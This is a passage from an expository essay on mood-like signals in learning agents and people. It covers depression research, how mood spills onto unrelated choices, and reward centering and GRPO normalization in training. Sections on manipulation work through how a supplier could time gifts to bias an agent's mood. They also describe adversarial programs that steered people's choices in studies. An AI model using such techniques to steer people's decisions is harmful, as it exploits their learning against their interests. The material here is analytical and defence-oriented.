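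The differences in learning rates between patients and healthy people are tiny, though. *Anhedonic Traits Do Not Impair Performance in a 3-Arm Bandit Task* reports that patients' rates are 0.107 standard deviations higher for punishment and 0.021 lower for reward. If you picked one patient and one healthy person at random, the patient would learn faster from punishment about 53% of the time. The results also varied considerably between studies. A more conventional analysis of the same articles found no difference in learning rates, only that patients' choices followed their learned values less consistently.

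Faster learning from punishment may also have more to do with anxiety than with depression. *Reward and punishment learning among people with a lifetime history of anxiety* examined anxiety, depression and substance use separately, and the main difference it found was faster punishment learning in people with a history of anxiety. *Individuals with anxiety and depression use atypical decision strategies* raises the possibility that researchers using a standard model mistake a difference in how patients make choices for a difference in learning speed.

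Depressed people could also learn at a normal speed from rewards that count for less. A learner's reward sensitivity, ρ, multiplies each reward before it enters the prediction error:

δ = ρr − v

Suppose the reward is always 10. If ρ = 0.7, the learned value settles at 7. If ρ = 1 and the learning rate is halved, the value still reaches 10 but takes about twice as long. The two faults look similar early on, and *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us* warns that small datasets are often not enough to tell them apart.

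Huys, Pizzagalli and colleagues (2013), in *Mapping anhedonia onto reinforcement learning*, tried to separate reward sensitivity (ρ) from learning speed using six datasets with 392 experimental sessions. Depression and anhedonia seemed to reduce reward sensitivity more than learning speed. A lasting bad mood would have this effect in Eldar and Niv's model, where the mood term f^m takes the place of ρ. But a permanently low ρ would have the same effect without any mood signal, so the result does not show that mood is the cause.

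Depressed people seem to have some difficulty learning from rewards. An earlier meta-analysis cited in *Anhedonic Traits* found that they did worse at reinforcement learning by 0.35 standard deviations, and by 0.64 in tests of whether people come to favour the response that is rewarded more often. *Anhedonic Traits* found that people with little capacity for pleasure learned normally when the best of three options kept changing, so the difficulty may depend on the task or on how severe the depression is.

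### Do surprises still affect mood?

If depression weakened prediction errors themselves, good and bad surprises should affect depressed people less even when there is nothing to learn. Rutledge, Moutoussis and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Association of Neural and Emotional Impacts of Reward Prediction Errors* by scanning 32 people with moderate depression and 20 healthy people during a task so easy that both groups chose correctly about 97% of the time. Prediction errors in the striatum were as strong in the depressed group as in the healthy one.

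In a separate gambling task, 54 depressed people and 20 healthy people rated their happiness. Surprises affected happiness about equally in both groups. Among 1,833 people who played the game on their phones, surprises had, if anything, a slightly larger effect on those with worse symptoms.

Depressed people differed in the baseline term of the happiness equation, which stays the same throughout the task. The baseline's correlation with symptom severity was −0.54 in the laboratory and −0.30 on phones. Depression therefore looks more like a low baseline than a fault in the running sum of surprises. Under the definition used for machines, a constant baseline is temperament, not a mood signal. But a mood that changes over weeks would also look constant in an experiment lasting less than an hour, so these results cannot distinguish temperament from a slowly changing mood.

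Results from learning tasks look different. *Treatment-resistant recurrent unipolar and bipolar depression* reports weaker reward prediction signals in several brain regions of people whose major depression had not responded to treatment. People with bipolar depression instead had stronger prediction-error signals in the dorsal anterior cingulate. The review *Dynamic dopamine signaling, prediction error, and microcircuit mechanisms in stress-induced depression-like behaviors* concludes that depression weakens the striatum's responses to good surprises but often preserves or heightens responses to bad ones. Depression may therefore affect how the brain uses prediction errors to learn, while leaving the errors intact. Severity could also explain the difference, because Rutledge and his co-authors did not recruit people with the most severe depression.

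Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics*, offer another explanation for why surprises seemed to affect depressed people normally. Depression and anxiety usually occur together, and the two might change people's reactions in opposite directions. The researchers used questionnaires to score 2,043 people separately on the general distress that depression and anxiety share, symptoms specific to depression, and symptoms specific to anxiety. Of these people, 1,142 also played the gambling game.

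In all three non-patient groups, surprises affected mood less in people with more depression-specific symptoms. The same was true of 116 patients with depression, anxiety or bipolar disorder (correlation −0.22). Surprises affected mood more in people with more anxiety-specific symptoms, but this was clear only when Wang and colleagues combined the non-patient groups, and it did not appear in the patients. The patient group was too small to show whether the effect exists in patients, since reliably detecting such a weak effect would take about 1,226 people.

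The opposite effects of anxiety and depression probably explain only part of the earlier result. The effect of anxiety was about half as large as that of depression, and Rutledge and colleagues had excluded people diagnosed with an anxiety disorder. A simpler possibility is that ordinary depression questionnaires mostly measure general distress. In Wang and colleagues' data, this distress was associated with a lower baseline mood and more caution about possible gains, in both patients and non-patients. The caution fits Botvinick and colleagues' account better than Eldar and colleagues'.

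### Explanations that do without a mood bias

In *What is mood?*, Clark, Watson and Friston (2018) propose that the brain constantly predicts the results of its actions, and that emotions reflect how certain those predictions are. They describe mood as a slower-changing expectation about that certainty. The technical term for this certainty is precision, which is high when a person expects little error.

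Suppose someone believes that a supplier's orders are worth 5 and then receives one worth 10. If they trust their belief and the new evidence equally, they should revise the estimate to 7.5. If they treat their belief as nine times as precise as the evidence, they should revise it to only 5.5. In the second case, the person sees that the order was good but barely changes their estimate. In Eldar and Niv's model, a bad mood instead makes the order itself look worse.

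*How mood tunes prediction* describes a depressed person as certain that the world is volatile and unpredictable, an anxious person as expecting the same with less confidence, and a manic person as very confident that their actions will turn out well. *Modelling mood updating* adds that in a healthy mood, beliefs are loose enough for events to change them. This explains why good news often fails to cheer up a depressed person, which the average of recent errors does not explain.

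*Predictive coding and neurocomputational psychiatry* extends the idea to bipolar disorder. In its equation, the weight a person gives to prediction errors rises too high in mania and falls too low in depression. In the simplest case, this weight is a learning rate that changes over time. But if a reward is always 10, the learned value moves towards 10 whether the rate is 0.05 or 0.5. A changing rate alone would therefore not produce the swings around a constant reward that occur in Eldar and Niv's model. To produce swings, it would have to be combined with variable rewards, or with beliefs already biased towards good or bad outcomes.

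Zavlis, Bentall and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Theory of Mood Instability*, point out that researchers use "mood instability" to mean at least three things: inertia, where an emotion persists; instability, where emotions change rapidly; and reactivity, where events provoke strong emotions. Depression tends to involve persistent negative emotions and weak reactions to events, while borderline personality disorder tends to involve rapid changes and strong reactions.

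Their theory tries to derive all three from the way people evaluate events. It starts from this formula:

felt value = 1 / (1 + e^(−π(R − μ)))

R is the outcome, μ is the reference point a person compares it with, and π is the weight they give to the difference. A felt value of 0.5 is neutral. If someone expects 10 and receives 12, the felt value is 0.73 when π = 0.5 and 0.98 when π = 2. A person with a high π therefore reacts strongly to small surprises, and larger ones can't add much. Zavlis and colleagues have reproduced all three kinds of instability in simulations, but have not yet fitted the theory to patients' moods.

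In a 2023 series of essays, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes informally explains depression and mania in terms of valence, a signal in the brain that marks the current thought as good or bad. People tend to keep and act on thoughts with positive valence and to drop those with negative valence. If the signal shifted so that nearly every thought came out negative, a person would abandon most plans before starting them, much as in depression. A similar shift in the positive direction would lead the person to act on whatever came to mind, much as in mania.

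Valence in this sense applies to one thought at a time, so it is not a mood signal, but a lasting shift in its level would affect everything a person considers. Byrnes's account fits the low baseline in depressed people's happiness ratings at least as well as the running-average theories do. It includes no cause or expected duration for the shift, so it would be difficult to refute with the experiments researchers have run so far.

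### Why one shared symptom is not enough for a diagnosis

Studies of patients have provided evidence about individual links in these theories, usually measured over minutes. Researchers have so far only simulated or hypothesized the full cycle from mania to depression and back, the effect of mood bias on remission, and the loss of optimistic neurons in depressed people. Testing the mood-bias theory properly would require measuring the same patients' expectations, moods and reactions to reward repeatedly, before and during an episode.

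Even in people, a single symptom is weak evidence of which disorder someone has. Zavlis and colleagues note that as many as eight in ten psychiatric inpatients report some mood instability, whatever their diagnosis. According to Xia and colleagues, doctors initially diagnose major depression in about 50% to 75% of people with bipolar disorder, because many first seek help during a depressive episode. Psychiatrists also consider symptoms such as changes in sleep and appetite, which have no obvious counterpart in a program that buys paper.

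Calling an artificial agent "depressed" because it has stopped acting could therefore lead an engineer to make the wrong repair. If the purchasing agent stops placing orders, it may have given too much weight to a few bad deliveries and learned values that are too low. A bad mood signal may instead be lowering every reward it receives, or its learned values may be accurate while a separate setting makes it too cautious. Unlike a psychiatrist, the engineer can often check these possibilities directly by comparing the learned values with the delivery records and then running a copy of the agent with f set to 1. Making the agent learn more slowly from bad surprises would help in the first case, but it would make an agent that was already too optimistic even more so.

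## Spillover onto unrelated choices, and manipulation by others

The purchasing agent may value a paper supplier less because losing at cards put it in a bad mood shortly before the supplier's last few orders arrived. An engineer who checked the delivery records would find nothing wrong with the supplier.

### The attribution problem

A mood signal of 0.76 could come from one big win at cards, a series of slightly better paper orders, or both. The agent has only the total, so it can't work out the cause, which is known as the attribution problem. In Eldar and Niv's model, the agent attributes its mood, good or bad, to whatever reward arrives next.

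A change in mood distorts how the agent registers later rewards, even those from a different task, but not the event that caused the change. When the agent wins at cards, it registers the win in the mood it was already in. Its mood then improves and inflates the rewards that follow.

An agent whose mood improves after one reward is sometimes right to expect more from later ones. If a supplier's order is unexpectedly good because the price of wood pulp has fallen, other suppliers will probably offer better deals too. A win at cards can produce exactly the same mood, but it gives the agent no reason to expect better deals from suppliers. Eldar and colleagues accept that mood may in some cases reinforce irrelevant actions.

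Useful generalization can be hard to tell from spillover in an agent's records, because two tasks may share an unnoticed cause. An engineer can tell them apart by letting a random number generator decide the card games. The game results then carry no information about paper, so if the agent's values for the suppliers still change with those results, that is spillover. The wheel-of-fortune experiment relied on the same logic.

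### How a preference reverses

Suppose that an order from supplier A is truly worth 10 and an order from supplier B is truly worth 11. The agent's mood bias is f = 1.2. It happens to deal with A when its mood is 0.8 and with B when its mood is −0.5, so it perceives these rewards:

A: 10 × 1.2^0.8 ≈ 11.6

B: 11 × 1.2^(−0.5) ≈ 10.0

If this keeps happening, the learned values approach 11.6 and 10.0, and the agent prefers the worse supplier.

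The mistake depends on how far apart the two moods are. The preference reverses only if

f^(m_A − m_B) > r_B / r_A

where m_A and m_B are the moods in which the agent meets each supplier, and r_A and r_B are the true rewards. With f = 1.2 and a 10% difference in reward, the moods must differ by more than about 0.52. Moods range from −1 to 1, so they can never differ by more than 2, and 1.2² is 1.44. This agent can therefore never learn to prefer a supplier if the other one is more than 44% better. With an f of 2.1, the average among Eldar and Niv's volunteers whose choices suggested positive feedback, the limit is much looser, and one supplier could be more than four times as good as the one the agent prefers.

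If the agent's mood is unrelated to which supplier it is dealing with, the errors mostly cancel out over many orders. A lasting reversal needs either few orders or a regular link between mood and supplier. This link can arise without manipulation. For example, if the agent plays cards every Sunday and usually wins, a supplier that delivers on Mondays has an unearned advantage.

Because mood multiplies the reward in this model, a good mood oddly makes a loss seem worse. A penalty of 10 is perceived as 11.6 in a mood of 0.8 and as 9.1 in a mood of −0.5. Eldar and Niv's experiment did not test this prediction, because its slot machines never took money away. The additive version of the model avoids the problem.

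### Options the agent has never tried

Mood can also affect how people judge new things, without changing anything they have learned. Bennett, Radulescu and colleagues (2023), in *Affect-congruent attention modulates generalized reward expectations*, taught 120 people how often each of six symbols paid out. Two paid out 25% of the time, two 50% and two 75%. The volunteers then watched happy, neutral or sad film clips and chose between new combinations of the symbols, without seeing any results.

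The most informative choices were between a mixed pair, with one 25% symbol and one 75% symbol, and either one or two 50% symbols, so both options were worth the same on average. People who had watched happy clips chose the mixed pair most often, and those who had watched sad clips chose it least often.

Bennett and colleagues attribute this to attention. In their model, a pair's value is the average of its two symbols' values, weighted by the attention each receives. With equal attention, the mixed pair is worth 50%. If a good mood draws 60% of a person's attention to the better symbol, the pair seems worth 55%, and if a bad mood draws 60% to the worse one, it seems worth 45%. A purchasing agent with the same habit would judge a cheap but slow new supplier by its price when in a good mood and by its delivery times when in a bad one.

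Eye-tracking partly supported this explanation. After the clips, people looked longer at the symbols that matched their mood, but only when choosing between two pairs, not between a pair and a single symbol. The result also depended on how the researchers measured looking time.

The effect of the film clips did not detectably vary with questionnaire scores for depression and hypomania, whereas the wheel of fortune influenced only people with unstable moods. This kind of spillover may therefore be more widespread, although film clips change mood by means other than prediction errors.

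The effect also lost more than half its strength from one block of choices to the next. No results arrived during this part of the experiment, so mood could not alter a learned value.

### Why some mistakes last

Once mood has altered a learned value, the error can remain after the mood has gone. Suppose an engineer discovers the purchasing agent's problem and sets f to 1 when the agent's learned values for A and B are 11.6 and 10.0. This prevents new distortions but doesn't correct the existing ones, so the agent still buys from A, which has the higher learned value.

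With a learning rate of 0.1, A's estimated value gradually falls towards its true value of 10. After 35 orders it drops below B's, which is slightly above 10 before rounding. The agent then tries B again and finds that B is better. By then, the mistake has reduced its reward by 35 units, one for each order.

If the agent had met B in a mood of −0.6 instead of −0.5, B's learned value would have been about 9.9. A's value never falls that low, so the agent would never go back to B, and its mistake would be permanent rather than temporary.

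A learner keeps choosing an option that it overvalues and soon discovers its mistake, but it avoids an option that it undervalues and so never collects the evidence that would correct the error. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will never sit on a cold one either.

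A learner can come to undervalue an option without avoiding it completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2020) gives the example of a learner that tries an option twice, where payoffs have a true average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the average of the two results is positive, the learner tries the option ten more times. If it is negative, the learner tries only once more. A first average of +1 typically shrinks to about 0.17 after the ten extra tries, but a first average of −1 shrinks only to about −0.67 after the single extra try. Across many such learners, the mean final average is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners have a negative final average.

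In this example, the bias grows in proportion to how much the payoffs vary. A mood signal makes perceived rewards vary more, so it should increase the bias. Giving a supplier a second chance also helps less if it comes soon after the first, because the agent may still be in the same bad mood.

Better reasoning only partly solves the problem. Denrell proves that most learners who handle probabilities perfectly still underestimate an option if they sample it more after good results. Their estimates are right on average because a few larger overestimates balance the many small underestimates. This holds when both the payoffs and the learners' initial uncertainty follow bell curves.

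An agent can protect itself by occasionally trying options that seem worse. If the agent with a value of 9.9 for B sends one order in 20 to B anyway, B's value should overtake A's after two such orders, or about 40 orders in total. But if B really were worse, these orders would be wasted. Denrell and March find a similar trade-off in learners that adapt more slowly or less precisely, which are less likely to reject a good option too early but more likely to persist with a bad one.

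#### When conditions improve

The same trap can stop an agent from noticing that its circumstances have improved. In *Adaptive learning can result in a failure to profit from good conditions*, Trimmer, Higginson and colleagues (2015) calculated the best strategy for an animal that must choose at each step between making an effort and resting. An effort succeeds 80% of the time in good conditions and 20% of the time in bad ones. Success brings +1, failure brings −1 and resting brings 0. Conditions switch either often (probability 0.4 per step) or rarely (0.01), and the animal has to learn which.

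Even with the best strategy, almost one in ten animals was resting at any given time when conditions were good and unlikely to change soon. Most of these animals did not yet know that conditions had recently improved, because they could find out only by making an effort.

A long run of success can make this worse. After 20 successes in a row, an animal has good reason to think that conditions rarely change. A few failures then suggest that conditions have turned bad and will stay bad, so it rests for a long time. An animal that has had only five successes needs more failures to reach the same conclusion. This result assumes that good conditions are as likely to end as bad ones. If good conditions usually lasted longer than bad ones, an early run of success could make the animal more persistent.

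These animals have no mood signal, so mood is not necessary for this kind of mistake, but it could make the mistake more common. In good conditions, an effort is worth 0.6 on average. If a bad mood subtracts more than 0.6 from each result but leaves the value of resting at 0, the agent will rest even when it knows conditions are good.

Relying on outside pressure to keep an agent exploring can also backfire. Trimmer and colleagues found that after many failures, an animal that expected no pressure rested for 13 steps before trying again. One that expected to be forced to try on half of all steps, but never was, rested for 44. It had less reason to explore by itself because it expected to get the information anyway.

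### What it takes to manipulate a mood

Someone who wants to exploit a mood signal can wait for a good mood or create one. Suppose the purchasing agent is in a neutral mood, with f = 1.2 and η_h = 0.1, and a supplier sends it an unexpected gift worth 10. The running average of prediction errors rises from 0 to 1, which gives a mood of tanh 1, or about 0.76. The next reward then looks about 15% larger, because 1.2^0.76 is about 1.15. If nothing else surprises the agent, the average falls by a tenth at each step, so after about seven steps it has halved and a reward looks only about 8% larger.

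The effect lasts longer if the agent is also receiving large rewards, because each inflated reward is another pleasant surprise. Suppose the agent correctly values its regular supplier at 10 and has a value learning rate of 0.1. Seven orders after the gift, the agent's mood is still 0.79. The learned value of the supplier rises to 11.1 after 15 orders, although the supplier has done nothing different. If the agent instead updates its mood with unaltered errors, the learned value peaks at about 10.6 after seven orders.

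#### The cost

Whether a gift is worth its cost to a manipulator depends on what the agent evaluates next. A gift worth 10 brings a poor return if it only raises the perceived value of an order from 10 to 11.5, especially as only a tenth of the extra 1.5 enters the learned value. But the same gift would make a trial contract worth 1,000 seem worth 1,150, so a small gift can have a large effect if the agent decides after a single trial. This works only because the agent's mood responds to the raw size of its prediction errors. If the agent divided each error by the size of a typical reward in the contract task, the gift would have to be about a thousand times larger to have the same effect.

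Larger gifts bring diminishing returns. Gifts of 5, 10 and 20 make the next reward look 9%, 15% and 19% larger, respectively, and no gift can make it look more than 20% larger.

Regular gifts also lose their effect as the agent learns to expect them. With a value learning rate of 0.1, it expects 6.5 after ten gifts of 10, so the eleventh is a surprise of only 3.5. The supplier could then exploit this expectation by skipping a gift just before a rival's sample arrives. If the agent is in a neutral mood, the missing gift lowers its mood to about −0.57 and makes the reward from the rival's sample look 10% smaller.

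A manipulator may gain more by making a rival's product look bad than by making its own look good. An agent that overvalues the manipulator's product will keep buying it and learn its true value, but an agent that undervalues the rival's product may never order it again, so the error may persist. An effect can also outlast the mood if the agent makes a commitment during it, such as signing a one-year contract.

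#### Knowledge and control

The easiest way to exploit the agent's mood is to send it product samples after it wins at cards. This requires only a way to see the results or to tell from the agent's behaviour that it is in a good mood. Creating a mood requires control over something that can surprise the agent and some idea of when it will evaluate the product.

The manipulator also needs to know which way the mood bias works. If f is 0.8, the gift of 10 makes the next reward look 16% smaller.

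### Steering learners that have no mood signal

A manipulator who controls the rewards doesn't need a mood signal to steer people's choices. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) fitted a neural network to the choices of 484 people in a simple game, so that it could predict what a person would do next. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second program, the adversary, to manipulate the network, and tested the adversary on 157 new people.

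On each turn, a player chose the left or right square and saw a smiling face for a reward or a sad face for no reward. The adversary decided in advance which squares would give a reward on that turn, and it tried to make the player prefer a target square. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game, so it couldn't simply assign more to the target.

People chose the target 70% of the time. The adversary rewarded the target early on, until the player had settled on it. It then assigned many of the other square's rewards to turns when the player was unlikely to choose that square, so the player never saw most of them. This strategy exploited the hot stove effect. The player's values could fairly summarize the rewards he or she had received, but the adversary had selected those rewards.

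The same approach worked on a textbook agent that had no mood signal and learned a separate value for each square. An adversary trained against that agent made it choose the target 73.4% of the time.

An adversary needed a good model of its victim. The adversary trained on people got the textbook agent to choose the target only 55.2% of the time. The adversary trained on the textbook agent got the network that imitated people to choose the target 58.1% of the time. Choosing at random would have given 50%.

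The adversary could also increase people's errors without seeing their responses. In another game, people had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could decide only when the rare symbols appeared. People made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

Dezfouli and colleagues also used a ten-round trust game, in which a person invested money, the experimenter tripled it, and the adversary decided how much to give back. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and gave back nothing in the last round. Another adversary, trained with the same technique to equalize both sides' earnings, reduced the gap in earnings.

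Other researchers have turned the game with two squares into a competition, which Ohad Dan, Ori Plonsky and Yonatan Loewenstein describe in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*. Teams designed reward schedules to bias people's choices as strongly as possible, again with 25 rewards on each side. The organizers recruited 3,521 people. According to AlphaGalileo's *Beyond intuition*, mathematical models of learning were more effective than psychological intuition. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* describes one entry, which gave its target side a regular pattern of rewards with gradually lengthening gaps and suspended the pattern whenever the player chose the other side.

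People differ in how easy they are to steer. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues used small neural networks to analyse how adversaries change people's choices. A person's behaviour before any manipulation predicted how susceptible they would be (correlation −0.60). About 36% of people resisted, and they had been almost indifferent between the options beforehand. A manipulator with access to people's past choices could therefore identify susceptible people in advance.

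#### What a mood signal would add

These experiments show that ordinary learning is enough to make an agent exploitable, so a mood signal can't be the only cause. A mood signal would, however, let someone influence a choice from outside the task. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary could bias a choice between two squares because it controlled the rewards for each square. With a mood signal, someone who controls only the card game can influence which paper the agent buys.

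A mood signal might also make an agent easier to manipulate without a detailed model of it. The adversaries transferred poorly between people and the textbook agent because their tactics depended on how each one learned. Sending a gift before the sample, however, should have some effect on any agent with an f above 1, whatever its learning rates. But a weak mood bias of f = 1.2 cannot make the agent choose one option over another that is more than 44% better, whereas an adversary that hides an option's rewards can make a good option look worthless.

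None of these experiments compared agents with and without a mood signal. A direct test would take two copies of the same agent, set f to 1 in one and 1.2 in the other, and train a separate adversary against each with the same budget. Any extra bias in the second copy's choices would show how much more exploitable the mood signal had made it. Each adversary would also need to control an unrelated task, because that is where the two copies should differ most.

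### Can an agent discount its luck?

An agent that can identify the cause of its good mood could correct for it. If the purchasing agent traces its mood to cards, it can ignore the mood when it evaluates paper. Eldar and colleagues treat mood as an approximate substitute for inferring shared causes, so an agent that can infer those causes has less need for mood.

The agent can keep a separate running average for each source of surprise and weight each one by its relevance to the task at hand. Cards would get a weight of 0 when the agent buys paper, and the price of wood pulp might get a weight close to 1. If the agent is unsure how relevant a source is, it can use a weight in between. With a weight of 0.3, a mood of 0.76 would make the next order look 4% larger instead of 15%.

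The agent can also correct old values if it has kept a record of its moods. If it perceived an order from A as worth 11.6 in a mood of 0.8, it can divide 11.6 by 1.2^0.8 to recover the true value of 10. With this correction, the engineer in the earlier example would not have had to wait 35 orders.

Both corrections depend on the agent correctly identifying the cause of a surprise, and a manipulator has an incentive to mislead it. A supplier could disguise its gift as a general fall in prices, and the agent would then give the surprise a high weight. Too much suspicion is also a problem, because an agent that dismissed every good surprise as luck would be as slow as an ordinary learner to notice that all its suppliers had improved.

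Even discounting mood perfectly would remove only the part of the problem that mood causes. Trimmer and colleagues' animals knew the exact probabilities in their world, and some of them still rested when conditions were good. The textbook agent had no mood to discount, and the adversary steered it slightly more successfully than it steered people.

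## Reinforcement learning agents with affect-like signals

Researchers have been giving learning programs emotion-like signals since at least 1982, and some standard algorithms contain a shared number that rises and falls with the agent's rewards. Few of these numbers meet the definition of a mood signal. Those that come closest make rewards look smaller after a run of good luck, whereas Eldar and Niv's model makes them look larger.

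### Early artificial emotions

*Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) surveyed 52 papers. Many of the early systems derived emotions from a robot's simulated body. In a design by Gadanho and Hallam, hunger rose when the robot lacked resources, pain rose when it hit something, and restlessness rose when it made no progress. Collisions caused fear, but less of it if the robot was hungry or restless. Other designers calculated well-being from the total gap between the body's current and ideal levels, and some treated a rise in well-being as happiness. Like a mood, this kind of well-being has no particular object, but it depends on what the agent lacks rather than on what it expected.

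A second group of systems used appraisals, which are general judgements about a situation, such as how new it is or how close the goal is. A third group used rewards and learned values directly. In 1982, Bozinovski treated the total reward that an agent expects from an action as an emotion. This produced a forerunner of Q-learning, now a standard method for learning the values of actions. Salichs and Malfaz defined an agent's fear of a state as the worst value it had ever learned for that state. This fear never fades, but it is not a mood signal because it applies to only one state. Others used prediction errors or average rewards.

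Some of these emotions changed the agent's reward, its learning settings or its choice of actions, while others had no effect on learning. In Moerland and colleagues' scheme, a mood bias would be an emotion that comes from prediction errors and changes reward.

### Subtracting the average reward

*Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) studied how subtracting a running average of reward affects learning in tasks with no natural end, such as managing a queue.

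In one of their examples, an agent moves around a loop of three states and receives a reward of 3 once per lap, so its average reward is 1 per step. With γ = 0.99, the true values of the states are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. The agent has to learn a value of about 100 for each state before it can learn the small differences between them. If it first subtracts the average reward from each reward, the values are only 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01.

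The simplest way to estimate the average is to update it with each reward. A second method updates it with the prediction error:

δ = r − r̄ + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + η_v δ

r̄ ← r̄ + η_r δ

Here r̄ is the estimated average reward and η_r is its learning rate. The last line is very close to a mood signal, because r̄ is a single number that accumulates prediction errors from every situation and affects how the agent registers the next reward. However, old errors never fade from r̄, so it stays close to the average reward instead of returning to zero.

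The more important difference is the direction of the effect. For small changes in a shared signal s, both kinds of agent follow the same equation:

perceived reward ≈ r + κs

If s is an average that the agent subtracts, κ = −1. If s is Eldar and Niv's mood signal, κ = r ln f, which is about +4 for a reward r of 10 and a mood bias f of 1.5. A pleasant surprise raises s in both cases, so the feedback has the same sign as κ.

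Suppose a paper supplier yields a reward of 10 at every step, γ is 0.99, and V and r̄ both start at 0 and have the same small learning rate. Both values settle at about 9.9. If the agent added r̄ to each reward instead of subtracting it, both values would grow without limit.

Naik and colleagues prove that Q-learning with this kind of centering converges when the agent keeps a separate value for each action in each state, under standard conditions on exploration and learning rates. They tested it on a queue of jobs worth 1, 2, 4 or 8, which the agent could accept or reject. With γ = 0.999, typical learned values were about 1,434 without centering and 0.5 with it. Adding the same constant to every reward changed ordinary Q-learning's performance but had little effect on the centered version's. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) later found that centering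 increased the reward rate by an average of 10.76% across several algorithms on simulated robots.

#### Spillover in the other direction

A shared average can still cause spillover. Suppose an agent plays cards and buys paper, its average reward is 10, and the average moves a tenth of the way towards each new reward. A win of 50 at cards raises the average to 14, so the next paper order, worth the usual 10, counts as −4 instead of 0, which makes the supplier look worse. With a learning rate of 0.001 instead of 0.1, the average would rise only to 10.04, so a slow average makes this problem very small.

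A lasting error in the estimated average doesn't change the agent's preferences, because it shifts all the learned values by the same amount. For example, if the estimate is too high by 0.25 and γ = 0.99, every value is eventually too low by 25.

Subtracting the average reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy only in tasks without an end. Naik and colleagues give the example of an agent in a maze that receives −1 at every step until it reaches the exit. The best policy is to leave as quickly as possible. Subtracting the average turns every reward into 0, so the agent has no reason to leave. This changes the problem the agent is solving, even though the maze and its true rewards stay the same.

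### Advantages in language-model training

Developers often train language models to reason by having the model answer the same problem several times. A checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A widely used method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) then calculates the advantage of each answer:

advantage = (R − μ) / σ

R is the answer's reward, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards for its group of answers. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If six are right, the advantages are 0.58 and −1.73. A right answer therefore gets a larger advantage on a problem the model usually gets wrong.

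GRPO calculates μ and σ separately for each problem, so the advantages on one problem don't reflect expectations formed from results on earlier ones. The advantages in each group also add up to zero, so a mood signal that averaged them over complete groups would stay at zero however much the model improved. A useful mood signal would need a different input, such as the difference between the model's success rate on a problem and its earlier success rate on similar ones.

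Normalization can nevertheless change which problems affect training most. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that a problem's update is the difference between the average directions favoured by right and wrong answers, multiplied by σ. With eight answers, σ is 0.5 if four are right and 0.33 if one is right. If all or none are right, σ is 0 and the model learns nothing from that group. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will get all eight answers wrong about two-thirds of the time.

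Subtracting μ does not change what training maximises on average, but dividing by σ does, because it gives extra weight to problems that the model almost always or almost never solves. Bay and Yearick calculate that, in a dataset of 215,608 mathematics problems, the division raises these problems' share of the training signal from 13.9% to 24.7%. One variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the division. Another, DAPO, discards groups in which all the answers received the same reward.

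Some versions use one scale for all problems, which lets results on one problem affect the size of the update for another. This scale measures how much rewards vary, so it still doesn't record whether things are going well or badly. Ge and Liang (2026) found in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* that a separate scale for each problem worked better than a shared one for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. At 7 billion parameters, the difference was not statistically significant.

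### Momentum in the optimizer

In language-model training, the optimizer's momentum carries over from one problem to the next. *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (Wang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) investigates why earlier experiments had found little benefit from momentum.

They prove that, in a simplified model of this training, more momentum speeds up learning if the optimizer knows the exact direction of improvement and doesn't overshoot. In practice, the optimizer estimates the direction from a sample of answers, and the noise in that estimate can hide the benefit. With the usual setting, β = 0.9, the optimizer mostly averages its last ten or so adjustments. If the learning rate is small, the model hardly changes over ten steps, so averaging makes little difference. Reducing the learning rate shrinks the benefit faster than it shrinks the noise.

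The solution is to lengthen the average as the learning rate falls. In a simulation with ten possible answers and a learning rate of 1/4,096, the benefit of momentum was 0.05 times the size of the random variation between runs when β was 0.9, and 3.8 times when β was about 0.999.

Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter language model. After 150 steps, its accuracy was 44.2% without momentum, 44.3% with β = 0.9 and 46.1% with β = 1 − 10⁻⁹. Over so few steps, the last setting counts every adjustment since training began almost equally. Early problems can therefore influence the model's weights throughout the run, much longer than with ordinary momentum. This carryover still isn't a mood signal, because each weight has its own momentum.

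### Optimism that depends on recent results

*Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Moskovitz, Parker-Holder et al., 2021) describes an agent that adjusts its optimism during training. The agent has two critics that estimate the value of an action and often disagree. In its optimistic setting, it uses the average of their estimates, which tends to be too high. In its pessimistic setting, it subtracts an amount from that average that depends on how much the critics disagree.

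The agent picks one setting at the start of each episode, or attempt at the task. After the episode, it compares the total reward with the previous episode's. The agent becomes more likely to choose the same setting again if the reward has risen, and less likely if it has fallen.

If the total reward rises while the agent is pessimistic, the agent becomes more pessimistic in future, so success has no fixed effect on optimism. On simulated robot tasks, the agent became more optimistic over time when controlling a humanoid and more pessimistic when controlling a one-legged hopper. With a four-legged robot called Ant, it became more pessimistic for the first half of training and then more optimistic.

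Switching between optimism and pessimism seemed to help. The agent scored 13,144 on a running task called HalfCheetah, compared with 11,170 for a similar agent that didn't switch. It matched an always-optimistic version on HalfCheetah and an always-pessimistic version on the hopper task.

The agent judges each setting by true rewards, so inflated learned values can't make it more optimistic unless they also lead to better results. This removes one cause of runaway moods, but the attribution problem remains. Rewards usually rise during training because the agent is learning, but the agent credits whichever setting it is using at the time.

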